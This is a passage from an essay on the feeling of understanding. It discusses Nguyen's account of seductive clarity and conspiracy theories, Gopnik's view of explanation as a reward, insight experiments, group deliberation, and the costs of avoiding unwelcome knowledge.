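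A conspiracy theory, like Yudkowsky's encrypting device, supplies an endless series of puzzles with ready solutions. But anyone can check that the device's key decodes the stream, whereas the theory's explanations need not predict anything. The agent also builds the device for its own benefit, while Nguyen is mainly concerned with people misled by others or, without anyone intending it, by the systems they live among. A person who sought out such a theory because she enjoyed how easily it explained things would be manipulating herself. Nguyen thinks clarity is pleasurable, but his argument is mostly about how it can lead people to stop inquiring.

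He calls his account a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Experiments show that people more readily believe statements that are familiar or printed in a legible font, and the anagram studies show that a feeling of insight can raise belief. But those studies measured how true a statement seemed, not whether people stopped looking for evidence about it.

Because the feeling of understanding is unreliable, the philosopher J. D. Trout thinks scientists should largely ignore it and judge an explanation by whether it makes good predictions. Nguyen replies that this may suit a scientific community working over generations, but not a person who has to decide today how to vote or spend her money. He suggests being wary of unusually satisfying explanations, as people have learned to be wary of unusually delicious food. This could lead people to doubt true explanations, which can also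 be simple and satisfying, and he offers no test of how well people could tell the difference.

### A pleasure that rewards explaining

The psychologist Alison Gopnik sees the feeling of understanding as a reward. In "Explanation as Orgasm", she compares the pleasure of finding an explanation to the pleasure of sex. Sexual pleasure encourages people to have sex, which leads to reproduction, and on her account the pleasure of explaining encourages them to build causal theories. According to Cognition and Culture's *Explanations as orgasms*, she describes two feelings, a "hmm" that starts the search for an explanation and an "aha" that follows when the search succeeds.

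Evolution would then have had to reward a sign of knowledge, like a designer who can't reward knowledge directly. The sign only has to be right often enough. People can enjoy sex without reproducing, and Gopnik accepts that they can likewise have the feeling of explanation without the theory-building system having done its work. A false explanation could therefore bring the same pleasure as a true one.

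Gopnik's reward and Nguyen's stop signal are compatible, because a reward that arrives at the end of a search can both motivate the search and end it. Laukkonen favours a third function. He told PsyPost that feelings of insight may have evolved to help people choose quickly between ideas, since they could not get through a conversation if they had to weigh the pros and cons of every one. The anagram experiments support Laukkonen's proposal best, because they show that people use the feeling to judge claims, but not that they seek out puzzles to get it.

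The evolutionary part of Gopnik's view remains conjecture. The fact that explaining is pleasant doesn't show what the pleasure is for, and *The development of children's causal explanations* presents an evolved drive to explain only as "one possibility". The writer at Cognition and Culture agrees that the feelings deserve more study but finds Gopnik's wider theory, in which children learn much as scientists do, implausible. Keil and Wilson doubt that people explain things for any single purpose. A family at a funeral may try to reconcile the different sides of a relative's character to find a version of the person they can comfortably remember, rather than to predict anything. Their explanation may succeed even if it leaves out some of the truth.

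### What keeps people in touch with the facts

A false sense of understanding lasts longest where nothing tests it. Nguyen observes that a bridge-builder with a bad theory finds out when her bridges fall down, but moral and aesthetic judgements don't fail so obviously. Most people also can't check the evidence about the climate for themselves. In the experiments on learning progress, participants learned after every guess whether they had been right, so they had little chance to mistake a feeling of progress for real progress.

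Intelligence and training protect people less than one might expect. Kahan and colleagues (cited by Golman and colleagues) found that views on climate change were most polarised among the most scientifically literate people. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) found that people's thinking style did not predict how prone they were to false insights about anagrams.

Other people can help, especially if they disagree. In one experiment, managers from German firms each decided whether a hypothetical company should relocate, then joined groups of five that could request further arguments for and against the move. All the groups requested more arguments for the side the majority favoured than for the other side. The imbalance was greatest in unanimous groups, smaller with one dissenter and smallest with two. Scientific American reports that people are also less eager to settle on an answer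 when they expect to have to defend their decision. Correction works only if people trust those who offer it, and the conspiracy theories that Nguyen describes are designed to destroy that trust.

People also find it hard to forget something on purpose. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people forget unwelcome facts by not going over them, which takes time and may not work. A person can't erase last night's discovery and make it again this morning, as the agent with the switch could.

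Finally, ignorance can make a person's other needs harder to meet. Someone who avoids a diagnosis may lose the chance of treatment. Ignorance also may not bring lasting comfort. Smith and colleagues followed patients for six months after bowel operations that left them with an artificial opening in the abdomen. Those who knew that the change was permanent grew happier until they were about as satisfied with life as the general population. Those who might later have it reversed began slightly happier but became steadily more miserable. These patients had not chosen their uncertainty, but it seems to have kept them from adjusting to their condition, and people who avoid bad news may have the same difficulty.
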